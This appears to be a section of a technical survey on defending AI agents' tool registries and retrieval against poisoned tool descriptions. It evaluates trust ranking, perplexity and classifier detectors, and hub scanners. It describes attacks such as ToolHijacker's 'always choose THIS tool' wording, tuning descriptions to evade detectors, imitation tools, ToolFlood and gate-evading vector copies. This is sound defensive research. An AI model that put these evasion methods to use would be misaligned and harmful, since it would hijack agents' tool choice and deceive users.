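*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) scores documents by their similarity to one another rather than by ratings or claims. It relies on the observation that a poisoned document closely resembles the question but not the honest documents that the search returns with it. In the paper's data, honest documents had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, while poisoned documents averaged 0.35 to honest ones. GRADA fetches ten documents, uses PageRank's formula to pass each document's score to the others in proportion to their similarity, and keeps the five with the highest scores.

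The most effective version subtracts a penalty for resembling the question q:

w(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − 0.4 × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

Suppose two honest documents have a similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.5 each to the question. Their connection has a weight of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.42. A poisoned document with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.35 to each honest document would get a weight of 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.21 with each of them. Because this weight is negative, the poisoned document has no connection to the honest ones and receives no votes from them.

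With one poisoned document per question, this version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, another standard question set, from 55.7 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 29.3 to 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o. It worked less well on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. There it cut the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from 59 to 10 per cent, but it also lowered the share of correct answers when there was no attack, from 64.3 to 50.0 per cent. The documents needed for such a question may have little in common, so they don't raise each other's scores. An agent planning a trip could have the same problem, since it may need a flight tool and a hotel tool with quite different descriptions.

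Zheng and colleagues assume that poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved, and that the attacker has ignored how closely they resemble honest ones. Several planted documents can also corroborate one another. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found that defences based on agreement become much weaker when such a group makes up most of the shortlist.

### Two tools can both be right

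A false answer contradicts the true one. If one document gives the wrong name for Apple's chief executive, a program can compare it with documents that give the right name. Two tools that both claim to provide weather forecasts don't contradict each other, since both claims may be true. Even if one tool's description calls it the most reliable, the other descriptions are unlikely to mention that tool or dispute the claim.

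Tools overlap rather than contradict each other. *ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use Model Context Protocol tools, groups tools that could do the same job so that it doesn't mark a reasonable choice as wrong. A language model found 145 candidate groups, starting from pairs of tools with similar descriptions. ClaimTrust and TrustPropRAG would find plenty of agreement within such a group but hardly any contradiction, so they would lose the negative connections that help them separate true documents from false ones.

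*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the best competitor in the test with real web pages, depends on malicious documents contradicting honest ones. A language model answers the question from each document separately, and an inference model looks for contradictions between the answers. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and in a tie it prefers those that rank higher in the search. Shen and colleagues prove that, with enough documents, this set very probably excludes every malicious one if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the inference model rarely misses a contradiction between a malicious answer and an honest one. They consider the second condition reasonable because an attacker wants an output that honest documents wouldn't produce.

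The method gives no useful protection in tool selection, where the answer from a single tool document would be that tool's name. If two different names count as a contradiction, every document contradicts every other, and the largest consistent set contains only one document. The tie-break then picks the top search result, which may be the attacker's. If different names don't count as a contradiction, every document passes.

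It is more promising to look for contradictions between a tool's description and its own code. The official registry already has a policy against descriptions unrelated to their implementations. But finding these contradictions means examining each tool separately, so it doesn't provide connections between tools along which trust could spread.

### An imitation collects the same votes

Without contradictions, these methods would rely mainly on agreement and similarity, which an attacker can produce by copying. The attack by Dai and colleagues starts from an honest tool's description and keeps its meaning, so the imitation would probably be strongly linked to the original.

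Suppose a search returns an honest weather tool, an imitation of it and two other honest weather tools. The imitation and the original have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5. Under GRADA without the penalty, the original and the imitation each score 0.276, and the other two tools each score 0.224. If the shortlist holds two tools, the model must choose between the original and its imitation. The penalty makes this worse by widening the gap. If all four tools have a similarity of 0.5 to the request, the original and the imitation each score 0.334, and the other two each score 0.166.

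Honest tools may have few similar neighbours to vote for them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,756 distinct tools and found no pair from different servers with a similarity of 0.70 or more. A random sample understates the overlap, because it reveals a similar pair only if it includes both tools, and *ETOM* found overlapping tools. Among agent skills, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found more than a million related pairs. But if an attacker copies an honest tool that has no close neighbours, each of the two tools gets its only strong vote from the other.

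AuthRank handles imitations better because a newer document can cite an older one but not the reverse. An imitation published after the original would pass authority to the original and get none back. Registries usually know when a tool first appeared, so they could apply the same rule. However, a better tool published later would also pass authority to the older one, and further copies published by an attacker could cite the attacker's first imitation.

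The table shows how each formula would treat three kinds of tool, assuming that the imitation is connected only to a checked original and that an attacker's group has no outside connections.

| Method | Honest tool with no connections | Later imitation of a checked tool | Attacker's tools that support one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRank | 0 | 0, unless the original points to it | 0 |
| AuthRank | Lowest score | Lowest score | Older ones gain from newer ones |
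| ClaimTrust | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| TrustPropRAG | Keeps its starting score, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 | At most 0.7 |
| GRADA | Few or no votes | As many votes as the original | Gain from one another |

ClaimTrust and TrustPropRAG give honest new tools more trust than TrustRank does, but they also give an imitation nearly as much trust as the tool it copies. TrustRank avoids this because trust reaches the imitation only if the original's author links to it.

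### Attackers who know about the score

None of the main experiments with AuthRank, ClaimTrust, TrustPropRAG and GRADA included an attacker who knew how the method worked and wrote documents to defeat it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an attacker can matter. Its system screens new documents, ranks the retrieved ones by trust and compares answers from several models. It stopped almost all of PoisonedRAG's attacks when the attacker ignored the defence. But changing only the formatting of the poisoned documents got them past the screening, and the trust ranking and the comparison of answers then gave little protection.

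Operators of tool registries should expect attackers to adapt in this way. The ClawHavoc attackers had already inflated their download counts and ratings. If a score depends on the wording of descriptions, attackers could inflate it too, with very little effort, by publishing a tool, checking where it ranks and revising its description.

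## Detecting malicious tool documents by their wording

A detector that examines wording needs only the tool's document, so it can classify a tool on the day it is published. It could therefore cover new, unconnected tools, which TrustRank scores 0. On the Web, detectors of this kind looked for signs of keyword stuffing.

### What stuffing does to a page

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues randomly sampled 17,168 English pages from an August 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and judged each page by hand. They labelled 2,364 pages (13.8 per cent) as spam, then looked for features that a program could measure from the page alone to distinguish spam from other pages.

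The simplest sign is length. Stuffing can add dozens or hundreds of words to a page, so longer pages were more often spam, but in almost every length range most pages were not spam. Long titles were a better sign, because some search engines gave extra weight to words in the title. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam, though only 1.2 per cent of pages had titles that long. Average word length helped detect a rarer trick, running search terms together, as in "freemp3", to catch people who left out the space.

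A repetitive web page shrinks more than an ordinary one when compressed, because compression software stores a repeated passage once and then refers back to it. The typical page shrank by a factor of about 2.1. Among pages that shrank by a factor of four or more, 70 per cent were spam.

Stuffed pages also use common words in unusual proportions. On a typical page, about 38 per cent of the words were among the 200 most frequent in the collection, such as "the" and "of", but a list of search terms contains few of these. A spammer could hide the shortage by repeating "the", so Ntoulas and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 most frequent words appeared on the page at least once. The few pages that contained at least three quarters of them were much more likely to be spam.

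Their most elaborate measurement estimates how likely a page's word sequences are. It uses counts of every run of three consecutive words in the collection:

unlikelihood = −(1/k) × sum of log P(word | the two words before it)

In this formula, k is the number of three-word runs on the page, and P is the number of times a run occurs in the collection divided by the number of times its first two words occur together. The formula gives a high value for words picked at random from a dictionary. Very low values were suspicious too, probably because some spam repeats itself.

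Compression, the best single feature, identified only 27.9 per cent of the spam. Ntoulas and colleagues trained a decision tree, which learns a series of tests such as "is this value above 13.73?", on all the features together. It caught 82.1 per cent. Ten trees combined, each trained with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, caught 86.2 per cent and flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, a false-positive rate of 1.3 per cent. The trees were tested only on pages they hadn't been trained on, but all the pages came from one crawl, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a different collection.

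### Which features survive in a short description

Dai and colleagues give several descriptions of a tool that adds relations to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The honest description has 16 words, ToolHijacker's has 22, and the one from their own attack has 28. Texts this short contain very little for most of the web features to measure.

| Feature | What it catches on the Web | In a tool description |
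|---|---|---|
| Length | Pages padded with search terms | The malicious text may be only a few words longer |
| Long words | Search terms run together | Honest tools have names like "get_weather" |
| Compression | Repeated passages | The text is too short to shrink much |
| Number of the 500 commonest words used | Pages filled from a dictionary | A text of 28 words can't contain more than 28 of them |
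| Share of common words | Bare lists of search terms | In 16 words, changing one word moves the share by 6 points |
| Likelihood of word sequences | Random or ungrammatical text | Usable, with fewer words to average over |
| Specific phrases | Phrases that are more common on one kind of page | Usable, for example "always choose this tool" |

The compression test fails on very short texts because a compressed file needs a header and an initial dictionary, which can take up more room than the compression saves. In the 2004 crawl, 4.8 per cent of pages grew when compressed, and these were generally very short.

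Keyword stuffing can still work where a search matches keywords, but an operator could catch a stuffed description by its length alone. For agent skills, a detector can also read the full instructions. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that the median instruction file had 3,955 characters for skills the registry considered clean and 5,562 for those it considered suspicious. But if an attacker targets vector search with a single fluent sentence, only two of the web-spam features remain usable, the likelihood of the word sequences and the presence of particular phrases. Most of the detectors that researchers have tried on tool documents use modern versions of these two.

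### Perplexity and known answers

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(token | all the tokens before it))

Here n is the number of tokens. The part in brackets is the 2006 formula, with a language model's predictions instead of counts of three-word sequences. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A detector flags any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, on the theory that an inserted instruction fits badly with the words around it.

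Averaging perplexity over a whole description can hide a short odd phrase. Suppose a description has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, followed by five with a probability of 1/1,000 each. The whole text has a perplexity of about 44, but the last five tokens alone have a perplexity of 1,000. Windowed perplexity scores short stretches separately and flags the document if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

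Known-answer detection tests whether a text can divert a language model from its instructions. The detector prompts the model to repeat "Hello World!" once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the tool document. If the reply doesn't contain the phrase, the detector classifies the document as containing competing instructions.

Shi and colleagues tried all three detectors on ToolHijacker, with seven malicious documents in each library for each version of the attack. They set the perplexity thresholds using 100 benign documents, aiming to flag about 1 per cent of benign ones. The windows were five tokens long on MetaTool and ten on ToolBench.

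| Detector | Library | Prose version missed | Token version missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | MetaTool | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0% |
| Known-answer | ToolBench | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0.01% |
| Perplexity | MetaTool | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1.01% |
| Perplexity | ToolBench | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | MetaTool | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | ToolBench | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.99% |

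Known-answer detection missed all the malicious tool documents. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions having no instructions unrelated to the tool's task. An appeal to choose a certain tool is also mostly irrelevant to a model that has no tool to choose and only has to repeat two words.

Windowed perplexity did best, especially against the token version, whose text is less natural. But the detector's best result on ToolBench was to find two of the seven malicious documents while also flagging about 289 of the 9,650 benign ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct.

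Seven documents are too few to estimate miss rates precisely. Missing four of seven is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 18 and 90 per cent. Missing all seven narrows the range more, because that result would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 59 per cent.

Perplexity is also easy for an attacker to measure. ToolHijacker's token version includes a term that keeps it low during tuning. The attack by Dai and colleagues goes further by favouring wordings with lower perplexity than the honest description it imitates. In the examples they print from one run, two descriptions that won the selection had perplexities of 23 and 30, and two that failed had 62 and 74. If those are typical, smooth product copy has lower perplexity than terse technical prose, and a perplexity threshold would flag the honest tool before its imitation.

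### Orders, warnings and product copy

Dai and colleagues ran five other detectors on the descriptions from their study. Three combine keyword rules with further checks, and two prompt a language model to judge whether a description looks malicious.

The three detectors with keyword rules caught every description wrapped in a tag marking it as important. They caught at most 8.51 per cent of the descriptions from ToolHijacker, whose sample description contains the words "always choose THIS tool". One of the prompted detectors caught 85.3 per cent of ToolHijacker's descriptions on the researchers' own tool set and 78.7 per cent on MetaTool, but none from the newer attack on either set. The best results against the newer attack were 4.25 per cent on the researchers' own set and 6.36 per cent on MetaTool, from two different detectors. The percentages in these tests fit a set of 47 descriptions,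 so these two results probably represent two and three descriptions.

The newer attack depends on thorough tuning to evade detection. When Dai and colleagues stopped the tuning too early, the prompted detector flagged 54 per cent of the resulting documents. More rounds of rewriting removed whatever had triggered the detector. The full process takes about four and a half minutes per task on average, so an attacker can repeat it whenever a registry changes its detector.

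More sensitive detectors would catch more malicious documents, but honest descriptions have many of the same features. PromptLocate, a tool that looks for injected instructions, flagged every honest description that Dai and colleagues gave it. Tool descriptions normally contain many instructions. For example, the description of the honest knowledge-graph tool includes the instruction that relations "should be in active voice".

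Keyword rules have the same problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of Model Context Protocol servers, uses 31 search patterns to find several kinds of threat, including orders to ignore earlier instructions or conceal actions from the user. The patterns need many exceptions because harmless descriptions can also contain suspicious words, as in the warning "never treat this as an instruction".

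A language model that judges tools by their descriptions can also mistake powerful tools for malicious ones. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that Cisco's AI Defense scanner labelled legitimate tools unsafe because its language model judged powerful functions from the description without checking the code. Hu and colleagues inspected 200 supposedly harmless tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

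Training a classifier on examples gives better results, at least on familiar material. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that two trained classifiers performed well on malicious tool descriptions. It found no single feature that identified these descriptions, and concluded that detection depends on the context of the whole description. But the larger tests on agent skills show that a classifier can learn the wrong context.

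### Classifiers that learn the source

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines skills from public datasets into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 honest ones. This is indirect evidence about tool documents, because the malicious skills are mostly malicious in what they tell the agent to do, such as run an attacker's program, and not in having descriptions tuned to get the agent to select them. But the detectors read text, and the benchmark is large enough to show how they fail.

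Wang and colleagues trained three classifiers, the strongest of which uses TF-IDF word weights. They scored it with Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts performance on malicious and benign skills equally. With a random split between training and test data, the classifier scored 0.932. When they kept structurally similar malicious skills on the same side of the split, so that the test contained only unfamiliar families of attack, it scored 0.916. When the test skills came from datasets absent from the training data, the score fell to 0.665.

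On the unfamiliar sources, the classifier still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills. But it also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones, because it treated unfamiliar writing as malicious. Of those false alarms, 293 came from a single collection made up largely of benign skills about security.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, tried to do better with a small language model. Their detector takes a skill's instructions followed by the sentence "This AI agent skill is malicious", and scores how strongly the instructions support that sentence. It caught 95.6 per cent of malicious skills from unfamiliar families of attack, with a false-positive rate of 3.3 per cent. On skills from unfamiliar sources, it caught 97.3 per cent, but the false-positive rate rose to 36 per cent.

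This table compares detectors on the same unfamiliar sources. Wang and colleagues ran the last three with fixed settings and only on the skills' instruction files.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillScreen | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt and eight examples | 60.4% | 2.2% |
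| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

The trained classifiers catch nearly all malicious skills but also flag far too many honest ones. Prompted GPT-5.5 rarely flags an honest skill but misses many malicious ones. SkillFortify flagged honest skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so reversing its verdicts would have been more accurate on this test.

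Results on one of the unfamiliar sources show that a classifier can flag attacks without detecting what makes them malicious. The source contains 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills made from the same template, which differ only in their commands. A harmless skill might check how much disk space is free, for example, where its malicious counterpart deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 in every training run, apparently because the template was unusual, regardless of what the commands did. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless skills, so its classifications evidently did depend on the commands.

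If a registry set SkillScreen's threshold to catch 99 per cent of malicious skills, it would also flag 22.6 per cent of honest skills when facing new kinds of attack, and 50.5 per cent when facing new sources. Huang and colleagues think training on honest skills from more sources would help most. That seems right for a registry, which has thousands of honest listings to train on, although someone has to verify that they are honest.

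However well a detector reads instructions, it can't find harmful commands that an attacker has put elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues moved the harmful commands from 200 malicious skills into separate scripts and rewrote the instructions to sound neutral, SkillScreen's detection rate at its default threshold fell from 96.6 to 67.5 per cent. A tool document gives a detector even less evidence, because the tool's code may run on the attacker's server, where the detector can't inspect it.

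### Scanners that flag different skills

If one detector is unreliable, an operator might use several and act when they agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills on the registry at the end of May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 52.8 per cent of the skills. Of those flagged, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69 per cent of the total.

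Of the three scanners, VirusTotal checks files against known malware, and another searches text and code for risky patterns. SkillSpector uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. The registry's automated review, which drew on all three, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14.

SkillSpector, the scanner that examines instructions most closely, flagged 32,856 skills. The registry called only about 0.04 per cent of these malicious, compared with 0.3 per cent of all skills, so flagged skills were less likely than skills overall to receive a malicious verdict. The verdicts aren't ground truth, since a language model issued nearly all of them without human confirmation. But SkillSpector's flags are warnings about risk, and a registry that wants to find malicious skills can't treat them as evidence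 of malice.

Requiring the scanners to agree would reduce false alarms but miss most of what any single scanner finds. Accepting a flag from any one scanner would send more than half the registry to human reviewers.

### A question copied into the poison

Some detectors have much better published results than these. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) give a reason to distrust such results in document retrieval. Researchers in that field often test defences against poisoned passages made with PoisonedRAG, and the released code for that attack starts every poisoned passage with the exact question it targets, which is a form of keyword stuffing.

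A detector can score very well by checking whether a passage copies the question. Kumar and Sahaym built one that checks for little else, and on a standard question set it caught every poisoned passage while flagging 2.5 per cent of legitimate documents. They then deleted the question from each poisoned passage and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93 per cent of the passages, so the attack hadn't needed the copied question to be found, but the detector now missed 88 per cent of them.

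Removing the copied question also weakened RAGuard, a published filter that compares how well a language model predicts each half of a document and considers the document's similarity to the question. Its miss rate rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6 per cent. The first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, depended less on the question. It missed none of the poisoned documents before the change and 7 per cent after it, though it flagged about 15 per cent of legitimate documents.

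Length can be just as misleading. In a collection of medical documents, the poisoned passages were so much shorter than the clean ones that word count alone separated the two groups perfectly. A detector tested only on that collection could appear flawless by using length and ignoring content.

Kumar and Sahaym looked for such giveaways in 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison that contained the question, and another five had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate for the setting that the defence would use in practice.

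Their title refers to a further problem, which affected a detector they built. After they padded the poisoned documents in the medical collection to a normal length with shuffled words, the detector still scored a random poisoned document above a random honest one 95 per cent of the time. But the padding lowered the poisoned documents' scores, so at the threshold chosen beforehand, the miss rate rose from 0 to 98.6 per cent. With a new threshold that allowed 5 per cent false positives, the detector missed 32.1 per cent. A registry operator who sets a threshold using today's malicious tools could lose most of the detector's value in the same way, even if it still usually ranks malicious tools above honest ones.

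Looking for a copy of the user's question is an especially unreliable way to detect malicious tool documents, because attackers seldom know how users will phrase a request and so could rarely match it exactly. Filters tested on ordinary PoisonedRAG passages would therefore probably miss more malicious tools than their published results suggest.

Malicious tool documents can also contain telltale wording. For example, the prompted detector did well against ToolHijacker because that attack uses overt commands, which the newer attack avoids.

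### How many flags would be right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common malicious tools are. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, and a detector catches 90 per cent of malicious ones with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 50 of the tools are malicious, it flags 45 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 honest tools. The share of flags that are right is

45/(45 + 99.5) = 31 per cent

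If 1,200 tools are malicious, the same detector flags 1,080 of them and 88 legitimate tools, so about 92 per cent of the tools it flags are malicious.

Both cases are realistic. In its first count during the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi classified 12 per cent of ClawHub's skills as malicious, the same share as 1,200 in 10,000. In its own review at the end of May, ClawHub classified 0.3 per cent as malicious, which is close to the share in the case with 50.

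The next table repeats the calculation with error rates that researchers measured on web pages and skills. These rates may not hold for tool documents, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but don't predict how well each detector would work on a tool registry.

| Detector and test | Caught, of 50 | Honest tools flagged, of 9,950 | Flags that are right, 50 malicious | Flags that are right, 1,200 malicious |
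|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 45 | 100 | 31% | 92% |
| Ntoulas and colleagues' classifier, web pages | 43 | 134 | 24% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt, unfamiliar sources | 21 | 90 | 19% | 87% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar attacks | 48 | 328 | 13% | 80% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 49 | 3,582 | 1% | 27% |
| Word classifier, unfamiliar sources | 48 | 6,209 | 1% | 17% |

In the original study, 13.8 per cent of pages were spam, and the web classifier was correct for 91 per cent of the pages it flagged. With the same error rates, only a quarter of its flags would be correct in a registry with 50 malicious tools, because malicious tools would make up a smaller share of the registry than spam did of the pages.

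A detector can be useful even if most of the tools it flags are honest. In the first case, a reviewer who examined all of the about 145 flagged tools would find 45 of the 50 malicious ones. Examining 145 tools at random would turn up at most one malicious tool on average. Automatic removal is harder to justify, because the registry would delete about 100 honest tools to remove 45 malicious ones.

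The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the detector catches 90 per cent of malicious tools. If all 50 malicious tools had descriptions like those from Dai and colleagues' attack, and the detector caught 4.25 per cent of them at the same false-positive rate, the reviewer would examine about 102 tools and find two malicious ones.

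## Detecting malicious tool documents by unusual retrieval

A malicious tool document with normal wording might still turn up in searches more often than it should, and an operator can check for this without reading the description. Web researchers did something similar with links. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues (2006), in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation*, proposed measuring how much of a page's PageRank comes from outside a set of trusted pages. They called this amount spam mass. As a share of the page's total PageRank, it is

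m(p) = (r(p) − r′(p)) / r(p)

Here r(p) is the page's ordinary PageRank and r′(p) is the part that comes from trusted pages. To find r′(p), a program repeats the PageRank calculation without the random jumps to untrusted pages.

The spammer's 1,000 pages gave a target page 851 times the score of a page with no incoming links. If a trusted page is tricked into linking to the target and adds another 20 in the same units, the target's spam mass is 851/871, or 98 per cent. An honest page with the same PageRank might get 700 of its 871 units from trusted pages, so its spam mass would be 20 per cent. Spam mass can therefore distinguish pages that PageRank scores equally. Estimating spam mass on Yahoo's graph of links between websites uncovered tens of thousands of cases of heavy link spam.

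In vector search, documents don't pass scores to one another, so a program can't work out how much of a tool's rank comes from trusted tools. It can only count how many queries return the tool.

### Hubs in vector search

A hub is a document that a search returns for an unusually large share of queries. The hub rate measures this share:

h(d) = (test queries with d in the top k) / (all test queries)

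Since every query returns k documents, the average hub rate in a collection of N documents is k/N. In a library of 10,000 tools where each search returns five, the average is 0.05 per cent.

Hubs can occur naturally. Suppose the documents' vectors scatter randomly and independently around a centre, at an average squared distance V from it. The average squared distance between two documents is then 2V. In two or three dimensions, a document can easily have a neighbour much closer than that. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all distances are close to the average, so unless the collection is very large, a point at the centre is nearer to most documents than other documents are.

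Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found that real collections have almost no vectors near their centre. Their Black-Hole Attack puts malicious vectors there. When these made up about 1 per cent of a collection, they took about 30 per cent of the places in the top ten results. Because real documents cluster by topic, the researchers then placed malicious vectors at the centres of more than 3,000 clusters. This raised the share to 77 per cent on the question set HotpotQA.

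The attacker in these tests writes vectors straight into the database. A tool library that computes its own vectors from the tool documents wouldn't allow this, so the attacker would have to find a description whose vector lands near a centre.

### Detectors that look for hubs

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner for hubs. It runs thousands of test queries and gives a document points whenever it appears in the top 20, with more points for higher places. Documents with totals far above the median are suspicious. The scanner also measures how evenly a document's appearances are spread over n topics:

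spread = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where pᵢ is the share of the document's appearances that come from topic i. A document that appears for only one topic scores 0, and one that appears equally often for every topic scores 1.

In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, a reviewer would have found nine of the hubs by checking the ten most suspicious items, and all ten by checking 20. These hubs were built to attract queries of every kind, and their spread averaged 0.92.

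Hubs aimed at a single topic had a spread of only 0.06. When ten of them were tested alongside 15 harmless hubs that were retrieved for all kinds of query, the harmless hubs filled the top ten places on the list of suspects, and the scanner found none of the malicious ones. It found all ten when it ran only queries from the targeted topic, but an operator who doesn't know the topic would have to scan every topic. With 100 topics, reviewing ten items for each could mean checking 1,000 items in a collection of 5,000. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with low hub rates, and attackers who know the method, may evade the scanner.

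The choice of test queries matters a lot. Li and colleagues tried a simpler filter on their own attack. They used a small sample of the stored documents as queries, counted how often each document was retrieved, and removed any document whose count was more than twice the median for documents retrieved at least once. The table shows the malicious share of the top ten results before and after filtering, both when the attacker used the stored documents to place the malicious vectors and when the attacker used only public collections of questions.

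| Question set | Placed using stored documents | Placed using public questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% → 7% | 93% → 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% → 2% | 39% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% → 2% | 81% → 68% |

The filter nearly eliminated the first version of the attack but did little against the second on two of the three question sets. Questions and documents tend to occupy different regions of the vector space, so a filter that uses documents as its test queries rarely retrieves malicious vectors placed near the questions, while real users' questions do retrieve them. A tool library could have the same problem, because a description such as "Get current weather information for a location" is worded differently from a request such as "Do I need an umbrella?" An operator would do better to test with real requests.

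Changing the vectors to make hubs rarer lowered recall, the share of the correct results that the search returned. The best compromise among three such methods cut the malicious share on HotpotQA to 2 per cent, but its recall was only 59 per cent.

### Useful documents are hubs too

An operator can also check whether a document is a hub before adding it to the collection. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested a gate that counts how many of 5,571 reference queries would place a new document in their top ten. At the threshold they chose, the gate held back any document that reached the top ten for about four or more queries. It caught all the hubs built as vectors in the main test, and an average of 91 per cent of hubs when the attacker had to produce actual text.

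The gate held back only about 1 per cent of ordinary documents, but it held back 86 per cent of the 1,000 documents that real queries returned most often. Pathak and Sharma conclude that hub counts can't separate natural hubs from malicious ones, and that an operator would need to know where a document came from.

They also found that checking each topic separately added nothing, whereas Habler and colleagues found it essential. The results differ partly because the gate holds back everything above a threshold, while the scanner's reviewer checks a fixed number of items, so harmless hubs can crowd out malicious ones from the reviewer's list. Even with the gate, a malicious hub in a small, isolated topic could evade both the overall check and the topic check.

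Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, measured how retrieval changes when a system blocks or removes documents based on hub counts. The tests used 50 queries and samples of 3,000 documents from a medical collection. Blocking hubs at upload lowered ranking quality by 27 per cent, on a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Removing documents that became hubs later lowered it by 45 per cent. In one setting, the system kept nearly 97 per cent of the documents but excluded 64 per cent of the relevant results. The loss might be smaller in a system with more queries, because with so few, each popular document had a large effect.

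### Why a targeted tool escapes

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 test queries on a library of 10,000 tools, and each search returns five tools. Twenty of the queries concern weather. A legitimate weather tool that comes up for all 20 has a hub rate of 2 per cent, 40 times the average. If an attacker publishes an imitation with a reworded version of that tool's description, the imitation should come up for the same 20 queries.

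| Tool | Test queries that return it | Hub rate | Spread over topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad hub | 300 | 30% | Near 1 |
| Honest weather tool | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Imitation of the weather tool | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| One of 145 tools flooding the weather topic | 0.7 on average | 0.07% | 0 |

No threshold can flag the imitation without also flagging the honest tool. Running only the weather queries doesn't help, because both tools then have a hub rate of 100 per cent.

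The last row is based on ToolFlood, the attack that fills the whole shortlist. If 145 tools take all five places for each of the 20 weather queries, they share 100 places, so each appears less than once on average. Each has a much lower hub rate than the honest tool it displaces, so a detector that examines tools one at a time would flag the honest tool first.

Smaller floods also work. Jawad and Brunel found that when an attacker added only five tools, the model chose one of them for 64 per cent of requests, although the five filled the whole shortlist for only 31 per cent. They also tested six defences against larger floods, but none of these defences checked for hubs. One removed near-duplicates from the search results, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 84.8 to 83.6 per cent because the added tools were worded differently enough to escape removal.

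### Ten documents around one query

Pathak and Sharma (2026) then attacked their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. They assumed an attacker who knows the reference queries and the threshold and wants to control the results for one target query. The attacker starts with the target query's own vector. If a document with that vector would come up for too many reference queries, the attacker shifts the vector slightly away from the average direction of all queries until the gate would accept it. The attacker then makes several copies with small random differences.

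In a collection of 100,000 documents, these copies had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the target query, and about 0.68 was enough to enter its top ten. Each copy therefore almost always took one place, and ten copies took 9.96 of the ten places on average. The gate would have accepted all ten copies in 99 per cent of cases.

The attack also worked with ordinary text. Pathak and Sharma wrote documents that repeated the query's wording and added a false claim. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten results, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false claim for 88 per cent of the target queries. A perplexity filter flagged none of the documents.

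A check for unusually similar uploads caught every attack that added ten nearly identical documents together, so the attacker spread the copies further apart. The researchers then added a check for new documents that come up for the same reference queries. Against both checks, the attacker still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places undetected. Tightening the thresholds until the checks flagged 10 per cent of honest uploads didn't reduce this number.

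Finally, they trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads, using every measurement they could make from the vectors and the reference queries. It caught 4.2 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

That result depends heavily on which honest uploads the classifier had to distinguish from attacks. It separated attacks perfectly from groups of real documents in their natural positions, including groups on niche topics. It failed only against groups that Pathak and Sharma had moved to the kind of position an attacker would choose. They argue that a legitimate upload on a new niche topic would occupy such a position, which is plausible, but the real niche topics in their collection did not. If legitimate uploads rarely do, a filter could perform much better than 4.2 per cent.

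### The impossibility argument

Pathak and Sharma also prove a limit on filters that work at upload. Let A be the probability distribution of groups of documents uploaded by attackers, and B the distribution of honest groups of the same size. For any filter that uses only the documents' vectors and the reference queries,

share of attacks caught − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

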